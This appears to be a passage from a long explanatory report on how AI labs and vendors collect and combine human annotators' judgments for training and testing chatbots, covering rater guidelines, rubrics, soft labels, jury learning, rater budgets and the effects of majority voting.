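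The rules on offensive content also changed. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. A response could now repeat hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies without counting as a safety violation, as long as the model hadn't generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said the model previously could not use racial slurs at all. After a change in February, it could repeat a slur the user had typed but not introduce one.

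Google told the Guardian that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added a clause to its public policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. The clause allows exceptions, such as in art or education, where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. Bansal suggests that it formally recognizes the difference between producing hate speech and repeating it for a good purpose.

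Google's statement and Sawyer's account could both be true, because a company can change its instructions to raters without changing the policy behind them. But the public clause depends on whether repeating the words does enough good, while the raters' rule depends on who used them first. If a user types a slur and asks the chatbot to repeat it for no particular reason, repeating it passes the raters' test even though it benefits nobody. Raters often can't tell why a user asked for something, so it is much easier for them to check who used the word first. A company that wants high agreement among raters has a reason to prefer that test, even if it fits the policy less well.

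Frequent changes to the guidelines can also create disagreement. One GlobalLogic worker complained that the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to enforce them consistently. If one rater follows last week's version and another follows this week's, they may give opposite labels without either making a mistake. They might then hold a consensus meeting over a disagreement they could have resolved by checking which version each had used.

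Labels collected before a rule change can also keep the old rule in effect. Suppose a lab has 10,000 labels from when annotators had to reject any response that repeated a slur, and 2,000 from after it allowed repetition. Five out of six labels favor the old rule, so a reward model trained on all of them will score responses that don't repeat the slur about 1.6 higher (the natural logarithm of 5) than those that do. Later training will exaggerate that difference. The lab would have to drop or relabel the old items for the new rule to take effect.

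To relabel only the items affected by a rule change, a lab has to know which labels depended on that rule. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for every item. This would take annotators more time, but the records would also show which rules cause the most disagreement.

### Surge AI's safety guidelines

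Outsiders rarely see a vendor's guidelines in full. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (July 2025) described an 83-page document for annotators, titled "Updated Safety Guidance", that anyone with the link could read on Google Docs. According to the document's introduction, most of the changes allowed chatbots to do more than before.

Many of the rules draw fine distinctions:

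| Subject | Chatbot should refuse | Chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | How do I break into an office building? | How do people break into office buildings? (in general terms) |
| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of guns compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all push an "agenda" | A request for a good joke, if the joke isn't insulting |

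Without such examples, careful annotators could easily disagree about the questions on burglary. The information a burglar needs may be much the same in both cases, and a user who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. The rule has annotators decide largely by wording and level of detail, which they can see, so they rely less on guessing the user's intentions.

The document prohibited medical advice in all cases and required annotators to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". An annotator who considered such claims dangerous could not express that view through the label.

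The introduction also warned annotators that if they marked a response as unsafe but personally thought it was fine, "you may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". In Röttger's terms, the guidelines were prescriptive but used annotators' own opinions as a check. This passage gave annotators a reason to reconsider only when their own view was more permissive than their label, not when it was stricter. Advice like this could make a team's labels more permissive even where the rules were unclear.

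Surge AI replied that the document was "several years old" and purely for internal research, and that its examples were intentionally provocative. The company took the document offline after Inc. contacted it. The last update was dated July 16, 2024, only a year before the article appeared, though the first version may be much older. Inc.'s report does not connect the rules to a particular lab's model, so the document is better evidence of how a vendor writes guidelines than of what any chatbot learned.

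A lab may not know every rule that its vendor has written. In the same month, Business Insider obtained a Surge AI spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid when they helped fine-tune Anthropic's AI. According to *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025), the list allowed Bloomberg and the New England Journal of Medicine but ruled out The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that it had been unaware of the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it. Two annotators might therefore have agreed about which sources to trust because they both followed rules that Anthropic had not set.

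### Rubrics and written principles

A company can go beyond general guidelines by writing a rubric that specifies what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. Raters then have less to disagree about, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided what matters.

The earlier question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge shows how much a rubric's author decides. Suppose two food writers separately write rubrics for that question. They choose the same three criteria but weight them differently, and each response's score is the sum of the points it earns.

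| Criterion | First writer's points | Second writer's points | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right number of days | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the risk of food poisoning | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Uses no more than 40 words | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| **Total under the first rubric** | | | **6** | **8** |
| **Total under the second rubric** | | | **8** | **6** |

Every rater could give the same "yes" and "no" answers, for an agreement rate of 100%, even though the long response wins under one rubric and the short one under the other. The disagreement is now between the rubric writers, and nobody will see it if only one person writes the rubric for each prompt. Single labeling has the same problem, but here one person's choice affects every response to the prompt.

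In Dzieza's account, some professionals write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, others use them to grade chatbot answers, and still others write the ideal answer that a rubric describes. Someone grading a rubric may catch a missing criterion or a factual mistake. But the grader mainly has to decide whether the rubric is acceptable, and both rubrics for the rice question probably are. To learn whether rubric writers agree, a company could have two of them independently write rubrics for the same prompt, score the same responses with both rubrics, and compare the rankings.

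Experts can reasonably make some of these choices. A lawyer is more likely than a general rater to know which clauses a contract needs, and a rubric lets the company apply that knowledge to thousands of answers. Expertise settles fewer of these choices in creative work. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, discussed with the economist Tyler Cowen whether AI training should enshrine the aesthetic standards of past eras or current ones (Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*). Two excellent poets would train different models if one gave points for regular meter and the other for surprising images.

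Rubrics can also leave out something important. If an answer meets every criterion but is condescending, a rater can't lower its score unless the rubric mentions tone or leaves room for an overall judgment. Authors are more likely to miss such things when they are rushed. On one of her later Mercor projects, Katya had to write rubrics and find prompts that the model would fail, in the same time as before and for $8 less an hour. Other professionals complained that managers gave contradictory instructions, so some rubrics may reflect the latest instruction as much as the author's expertise.

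Written principles for a whole model shift the decision further, from the people who write rules for individual tasks to the company itself. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI has added rules for users aged 13 to 17, as Fox News reported in *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*. A rater who applies them doesn't decide whether a 17-year-old should get a different answer from an 18-year-old, because OpenAI has already decided that. The rater may still have to decide whether an answer encourages a delusion, so general principles leave more room for disagreement than a rubric does.

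Röttger and colleagues see a clear advantage in written standards because people can review, challenge and disagree with them. Outsiders can do this with the Model Spec because OpenAI publishes it. They could read Surge AI's guidelines only because the company had left them accessible. Mercor's contracts forbid workers to describe their projects in more than general terms, so a critic would have difficulty finding out what its rubrics reward.

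## Keeping the disagreement in the data

A company can train a model on every annotator's answer instead of settling disagreements first, so that a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote stay different in the data. This makes most sense when the company has asked annotators for their own views, because a single label would hide much of the information it paid for. But collecting several answers per item costs more, and a chatbot trained on all of them can still give the majority's answer nearly every time.

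### What companies already store

Labs can store each annotator's individual answers without new technology. For example, a lab that uses Scale AI's collection pipeline only has to keep the individual answers it receives.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset includes 40,476 preference pairs, each with an overall score and the separate scores and written reasons of up to three annotators. The separate scores show disagreement that the overall score leaves out. For example, the dataset card shows two pairs with an overall score of −2, meaning that the first response is better. All three annotators gave −2 for one pair, but they gave −1, −3 and −2 for the other.

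The written comments can also explain a disagreement. In the second example, a user wanted a program that reverses each word and then inserts the word's first letter between its other letters. One annotator marked a response down for using the first letter of the reversed word. Another called the code fully correct and said the request could mean either letter. A lab could tell from these comments, but not from the scores alone, that the prompt was ambiguous. However, because NVIDIA kept only the three scores closest to each other, the published scores probably leave out the strongest disagreement.

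Other public datasets keep individual answers. MultiPref, the preference dataset from the research institute Ai2, records which annotator gave each label. Google's DICES contains individual safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants talked to several chatbots and scored the responses. Each score links to the participant's pseudonymous profile.

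| Dataset | Items | People per item | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 preference pairs | up to 3 published | more than 6,400 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 preference pairs | 4 | 227 |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 60–70 | 173 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1 | 1,500 |

PRISM has the most varied participants, who come from 75 countries and wrote short descriptions of how they want AI to behave. But *Whose Gold?* points out that no two of them rated the same item, so researchers can use PRISM to learn what each person likes but not how often people disagree about a given response.

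*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how all 123 US raters judged the safety of all 350 conversations in the smaller of its two sets. With so many ratings of each conversation, researchers can draw small panels at random and see how much a verdict depends on who was asked. For example, if 30% of raters consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 22% of the time. Two companies that each hired three raters at random would reach opposite verdicts on that conversation about a third of the time.

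Stored votes show only the disagreements that the responses let annotators express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that models' responses are often too alike to bring out the main differences in people's values. To build a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, the researchers therefore prompted models to produce deliberately different responses.

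### Training on a soft label

The simplest way to use all the votes is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Suppose five annotators compare blunt and gentle feedback on a poem, and three prefer the blunt version. Majority vote would give the blunt version a label of 1, while its soft label would be 0.6.

The table compares the logistic loss, the usual training penalty, under the two labels. q is the label, and p is the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers blunt feedback.

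| Reward model's probability (p) | Loss with majority label (q = 1) | Loss with soft label (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, an output of 0.99 has almost no loss, so training pushes the model toward certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.6 and nearly three times as high at 0.99. The loss at 0.6 isn't zero because the exact split doesn't determine how a given annotator will vote.

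Training on the five votes as separate labels, three for blunt and two for gentle, gives the same average loss as training on a single soft label of 60% blunt and 40% gentle. A lab can therefore use soft labels without changing its training method.

But a soft label based on five votes is only a rough estimate. If 80% of all annotators would prefer blunt feedback, a panel of five would split 3–2 in favor of it about 20% of the time, giving a share of 60%. The standard error of a 60% share is about 22 percentage points with five votes and about 5 points with 104. DICES-350 has 104 raters, after Google removed those it considered careless.

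### Telling a tie from a split

Soft labels don't solve every problem with reward models. Even the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every vote couldn't identify the pairs of responses that divided annotators. A small gap between two responses' scores can still mean either that most annotators were indifferent or that they were strongly split.

To separate these cases, Zhang and colleagues had some of their more successful models predict an average reward for each response and a variance, which describes how much people's opinions of the response differ. The difference between two responses' rewards then follows a bell curve. They counted differences smaller than 0.5 as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as strong preferences. They trained the models to match the share of annotators who gave each verdict.

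Suppose two responses have the same average reward. An ordinary reward model would give them a gap of zero, but the bell curve's standard deviation (its width) makes a large difference:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Strong preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | under 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

The first pair is close to a tie, and a lab could safely let the chatbot give either response. In the second pair, nearly half the annotators have strong preferences, split evenly between the two responses. A lab might want to write a policy for cases like this or have the chatbot ask the user what they want.

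### Jury learning

A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not who they were. If 40% of annotators consider a comment about a religious group offensive, a company may want to know whether the 40% includes most of the annotators who belong to the group.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts how each annotator would label a new item and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count. The researchers used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators also gave details such as their gender, race, age and politics.

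The system works much like a service that recommends films. It combines information about the comment, the groups an annotator belongs to, and that annotator's own past ratings. It then reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. The developer fills 12 jury seats by specifying characteristics, for example six women and six men.
2. The system picks annotators at random who fit those seats and predicts each one's rating.
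3. It averages the 12 predictions.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result.

Suppose the system predicts that older annotators would rate a comment 1.5 on average and younger ones 0.7, and that the company removes comments with an average of 1 or more. A jury of six older and six younger people would average 1.1, so the comment would be removed. If the developer replaces two older jurors with younger ones, the average falls to 0.97 and the comment stays. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows a developer how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

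Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that gives one prediction per comment. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling annotators as individuals rather than as interchangeable members of a group. The ordinary model did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

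The researchers then asked online content moderators to design juries and analyzed the juries from 16 of them. The moderators chose 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset would have supplied. Their juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that had divided annotators more than usual.

Jury learning makes explicit whose opinions count, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is fair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and they recommend that companies disclose the makeup of their juries. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and an average error of 0.61 is large when a single point separates toxic from acceptable. Averaging over many jurors reduces the error, but not if the system misjudges a whole group in the same direction.

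A company can also use stored annotator identities to reduce dissenters' influence. *RE-PO* (2025), for example, applies the same principle as Dawid-Skene and gives some of MultiPref's annotators far less weight in training.

### More items or more raters per item

Every extra vote on one item uses money that could have paid for a vote on another. Google Research has studied this tradeoff for tests that compare AI models. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to judging a restaurant. 1,000 people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. The second approach reveals more about each dish but covers fewer dishes.

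The full study, which Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) published as *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulator that Google has since made public. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each item, it draws the share of people who would give each answer, based on the pattern in a real dataset.
2. It draws a chosen number of human votes from those shares.
3. It draws the same number of answers for model A from the same shares, so A imitates people as well as possible.
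4. It mixes the shares with random noise and draws model B's answers from the result, so B is a worse imitation.
5. It scores both models against the human votes, repeats the process 1,000 times, and checks whether chance could easily explain A's lead.

The researchers tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. They took their patterns from four datasets: DICES; the toxicity dataset used for jury learning; D3code, a set of 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people from 21 countries; and 2,000 tweets about jobs.

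The best way to divide the budget depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common answer matches that of the human raters. Total variation adds up the differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each answer. If people split 60–40 and a model splits 99–1 in the same direction, the model's answer counts as correct under accuracy, but the total variation is 0.78 (0.39 + 0.39).

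The table shows the smallest budget that reliably distinguished the two models when B's shares contained 30% noise, and the best number of raters per item for that budget.

| Pattern taken from | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
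| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were usually best. Combining many answers hides the noise in model B, so its score approaches A's. The exception had 12 possible answers, and in other simulations the best number of raters also rose with the number of possible answers. For total variation, dozens of raters or more were best, because you can't tell how people split from a few votes.

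Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that a reliable test often needs more than ten. That advice applies to tests of how well a model reflects the range of opinion. If a lab only wants to know which of two responses most people prefer, their results mostly favor using more items with one rater each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found, using real ratings, that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

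Using very high numbers of raters per item also calls for some caution. Five hundred ratings with 80 raters per item cover only about six conversations. Six are enough in the simulator because model B is worse on every item in the same way, but a real model might handle insults well and medical questions badly, which six conversations could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues also measured reliability by the width of confidence intervals, and found that one to eight raters per item were best for total variation by that measure. They haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data, which they say would have cost more than their lab could afford.

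Later work suggests that the best number of responses per item may be lower. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, a 2026 study that accounts for differences between individual annotators, needed 40 instead of 100 on two measures when it resampled the data differently.

### Cost, errors and privacy

Cost is a serious objection when each judgment takes a professional several hours, but less so for simple comparisons. At the prices in Skywork-Reward-V2, a test with 1,000 ratings would cost $100 to $700. A lab that already pays three people per item can keep all three votes at almost no extra cost.

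A lab could also collect several votes on part of its data and have a model predict the splits on the rest, though the choice of model matters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label, using data that included HelpSteer2. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with similar models trained on human feedback. On items where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 18% of comparisons. The DeepSeek models they tested are well behind the models of late 2026, but training on problems with one right answer may still lead a model to predict a single answer even where annotators disagree.

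Keeping every vote means keeping mistaken ones. If two out of five annotators believe a false claim, a soft label trains the model to assign some probability to that claim. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* therefore recommends handling disagreement differently depending on the task. Annotators who count how often a name appears in a document should agree, so a company should correct their differences. Differences over whether a text is sexist are worth keeping because annotators draw on their own experience and beliefs to judge it, though some of their answers will still be careless.

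DICES handles careless raters sensibly. Google removed 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Unlike agreement scores, these criteria don't penalize someone for holding an unusual opinion.

Annotators' privacy is harder to protect when a lab also stores personal details about them. Among the 11,262 annotators in the jury learning test, only 54 were Hispanic, male and conservative. Adding age, education and whether they had children might identify some of them, even without names. Gordon and colleagues warn that outsiders could link such records to other data. Google asked DICES raters for consent and let them decline any question about themselves. A lab can reduce the risk further by storing only a random ID for each annotator, which is enough to find people who consistently disagree with the majority. Soft labels don't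 require even an ID, but without personal details a lab can't choose a jury by group.

### One answer for everyone

A chatbot usually has to give one answer, even if the lab has stored all the annotators' votes. Soft labels don't change this, since later training can still make the chatbot side with a 60% majority about 98% of the time. To use the disagreement, a lab has to change what the chatbot does when people are divided.

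When a request is ambiguous, a model can ask the user what they want or give an answer that covers several readings. Current tests may discourage asking. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to ambiguous prompts, those that covered several readings averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. On the divisive prompts they found in WildBench, a model that asked for clarification lost five times out of six.

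The chatbot could also give different users different answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data to study models fine-tuned to individual preferences. This approach is appealing for disagreements about length or tone, since giving one user shorter answers affects nobody else, but it is a poor fit for dangerous requests, because the user who wants the answer may not be the person it harms. A lab still needs one policy for those requests, but it could use a record of the votes to estimate how many people that policy is likely to upset.

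### Whether labs train chatbots this way

None of the research on soft labels and juries described above reports deploying a chatbot trained on annotators' vote shares or a chosen jury's judgments. Zhang and colleagues call majority vote the standard way to prepare preference data, and leave training chatbots with their new reward models to future work. NVIDIA published annotators' individual scores for HelpSteer3 but combined them to train its reward models. Google's DICES dataset and its research on the number of raters per item are about testing models.

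OpenAI has shown interest in the idea with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a prototype that pairs contested prompts with rubrics written by members of the public, so that researchers can see why people prefer one response to another. Mitchell Gordon, a coauthor, helped create jury learning. The researchers used the resulting scores to compare the behavior of GPT-5 models and released the data, but they don't report training a deployed model on it. Labs disclose little about their current preference data, so some may already train on vote shares without having published it.

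## How much the choice of rule changes labels and models

When a company combines several people's answers into one label, changing the rule for combining them can change anywhere from a few percent to nearly a third of the labels. A ranking of a handful of AI models often still stays the same, because most of the changes cancel out. The effect on a chatbot trained on the changed labels is much less clear, since few researchers have trained the same chatbot under several rules and compared the results.

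### Two groups of annotators and a rule for ties

*Whose Gold?* measures how much labels depend on who gives them. It uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 preference pairs. The study gives every pair one label from the crowdworkers and one from the experts, then counts how often the two groups chose opposite winners.

The experts and the crowdworkers pick opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule for ties. The tie rule matters so much because each group has only two members, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Suppose one expert prefers response A, the other prefers B, and both crowdworkers prefer B. The table shows how three of the study's rules handle this pair, and how often each rule produces opposite winners across the whole dataset.

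| Rule when a group is split | Experts' label | Crowdworkers' label | Opposite winners in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | Tie | B | 2.5% |
| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | B | B | 9.4% |
| Choose A over B, and B over a tie | A | B | 29.8% |

The two groups contradict each other on this pair only under the last rule. MultiPref's labels for B outnumber those for A by 1.78 to 1, so giving split votes to A creates many conflicts with groups that chose B.

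To avoid picking a rule, *Whose Gold?* relies mainly on the 2,885 pairs on which both groups were unanimous. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. The 2.5% figure is the same 265 pairs as a share of the whole dataset, because if every split counts as a tie, the groups can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous. The study calls 9.2% a floor, on the grounds that unanimous pairs are the easier ones. That is reasonable if groups that split would show a clear preference with more votes, but some may really be divided.

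A smaller comparison gave a similar result. On 246 items from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers had the same opinions. Suppose all four annotators came from one group that split 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, so that two people agreed 73% of the time. If a researcher divided the four into two teams of two, then when both teams were unanimous on a pair of responses, they would pick opposite winners about 7% of the time. If everyone instead agreed on 46% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, two people would still agree 73% of the time, but the teams would pick opposite winners in about 11% of those unanimous cases.

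*Whose Gold?* reports no such baseline, so its 9.2% shows how much labels can change with different annotators, but not how much of that change comes from expertise. One way to check would be to pair each expert with a crowdworker and compare the two mixed teams.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

The study also ranked the six models that wrote MultiPref's responses. The order was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers', even under the rule that reversed 29.8% of the winners.

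This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose that a change of annotators reverses a share f of the labels at random, and that there are no ties. A model that used to win a share w of its comparisons now wins

w(1 − f) + (1 − w)f = w + f(1 − 2w)

With f at 29.8%, a 60% win rate falls to 54%, and a 55% win rate falls to 52%. Every model's win rate moves toward 50%, but the models' ranking stays the same as long as f is below 50%.

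The models' ranking changes only if the reversals favor some models over others. For example, crowdworkers might like a fluent model whose errors experts would notice. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. These shifts could have changed the ranking, since two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places. When the study drew new random samples of the items, at least one model changed position 28% of the time.

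One rule, which chose A over a tie and a tie over B, did change the ranks of four of the six models. The reverse rule changed none, so the study attributes the change to the dataset's lean toward B rather than to any difference between experts and crowdworkers.

Longer rankings are more likely to change when the annotators change, because their models have closer win rates. The study estimated how often a change of annotators would change the rank of at least one model if the models' win rates were evenly spaced over the same range.

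| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These estimates assume that the models' win rates shift independently, and six models are too few to test that properly. A change in rank may also be trivial, since two models a point apart are about equally good, though it matters more to a company that wants to advertise first place.

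### When individual labels matter more than the ranking

A company can't rely on changes canceling out when it uses each label separately. For example, companies often test an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Whose Gold?* tested three open-weight judges from two companies on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a company could make its judge look slightly better by comparing it with crowdworkers instead of experts.

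Other choices affected the judges much more. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed between 24% and 45% of their verdicts. Changing only the format in which one judge had to answer left its verdict the same on just 47% of items.

The study suggests that reward models, which also learn from individual labels, are at risk too, but it didn't train any. The effect probably depends on which labels change. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, reversing 9.2% of the labels at random would lower that share to about 74% and shrink the gap between the two reward scores from 1.39 to 1.07, but A would still score higher. If most of the reversals fell on medical questions, however, the reward model could learn the opposite preference there, and an average over all subjects would barely show it.

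The study found that the two groups' labels differed about half the time, whether the pairs came from models of similar quality or models far apart in quality. It doesn't report results by subject, which would be more useful to a lab training a reward model.

### Keeping only the consistent annotators

A company can also change its labels by deciding whose votes to count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The test had four steps:

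1. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. The researchers kept only the themes on which all three models agreed.
2. For each annotator, the researchers measured how much the ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated.
3. They split the annotators at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half.
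4. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They did this with all the annotators and with each half separately.

In one study, the more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The detailed results in PluriHarms suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. The verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The headline figure seems to add the two counts together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Some verdicts would also flip between two random halves of the annotators, especially on prompts with ratings close to 50.

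A more serious weakness is that the consistency measure may partly reward blanket strictness. Suppose one prompt asks how to support a friend who self-harms and another asks for methods. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 has drawn a sensible distinction, but looks far less consistent than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm, because the first annotator's ratings vary more within one theme. This could help explain why the "consistent" half was stricter.

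Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. A company that wants to remove unreliable annotators would do better to check them with pairs like these, though this result comes from only three pairs.

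Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so a company couldn't use these traits to screen annotators in advance. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### When several answers are acceptable

If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, a chatbot could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A company that keeps only the most popular answer loses the other one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens.

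Researchers showed 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work, each with three AI responses. Three participants judged each prompt's responses and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. A rule that kept one winner would have discarded the others. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie.

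Counting only winners also misrepresented overall support. The response in the third position won on 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

However, the 79% figure is weak evidence about culture. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response at random with that probability, at least two responses would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts. The stricter count is also close to chance, since all three participants accepted more than one response on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% under random acceptance.

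The participants' written reasons are more informative. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication. Both are sensible ways to answer. The study can't show how common such cases are, and with three people per prompt, a "majority" may be only two.

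A reward model could score both answers almost equally, so it wouldn't necessarily discard the second one. Chatbot training might later exaggerate the small gap between the scores and eliminate the second answer. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so they couldn't test this.

### Whom the majority label represents worst

A majority label can match some annotators' judgments much better than others', and many existing datasets use majority labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 48 used a simple majority to settle disagreements, 27 brought in additional annotators, eight held meetings and nine dropped the contested items.

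*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on eight tasks, including judging hate speech, recognizing emotions and deciding whether a text was positive or negative.

On joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. On disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On positive and negative texts, about 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. But these annotators had labeled only 40 texts each on average, and with so few, chance alone can easily move a person's kappa by 0.15.

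The researchers could compare demographic groups only on the positive and negative texts:

| Group | Average kappa with the majority label |
|---|---|
| White annotators | 0.42 |
| Black annotators | 0.37 |
| Moderates | 0.42 |
| Conservatives | 0.40 |
| Liberals | 0.38 |

The gap between White and Black annotators was statistically significant, while the gaps between political groups and between men and women were not. Of the groups that clearly differed, Black annotators agreed with the majority label least. But race explains little about who ends up in the minority on this task, because the gap of 0.05 is small next to the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time.

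The comparison leaves out the smallest groups, which may fare worst. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded any group with fewer than 50 annotators, such as Middle Eastern people, of whom there were two. Existing data can't easily fill the gap, because more than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* don't report their annotators' demographics.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) supports the same conclusion for AI safety labels. It describes models that learn rules to predict which items a group will consider unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged items the majority had labeled safe. These rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White annotators and other groups that were the largest in their category, probably because the majority label already reflected their views. The analysis counted only items that a group considered unsafe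 and the majority considered safe, so it doesn't show where majority labels were too strict for a group.

### Classifiers trained on contested posts

A classifier sorts text into categories, so its errors are easier to measure than a chatbot's. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts.

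In the test set, annotators disagreed on 950 posts. On 42.6% of these, every annotator chose either hateful or offensive, which is more than the one-third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. On the other 57%, at least one annotator chose normal, so annotators disagreed more often about whether a post was harmful at all than about how harmful it was.

Many annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive seem to have read it carefully. HateXplain asked annotators to mark the words that justified their label. In 58% of cases where two annotators chose different labels, both had marked more than half of the words that either had marked. Some marked exactly the same words. They apparently saw the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

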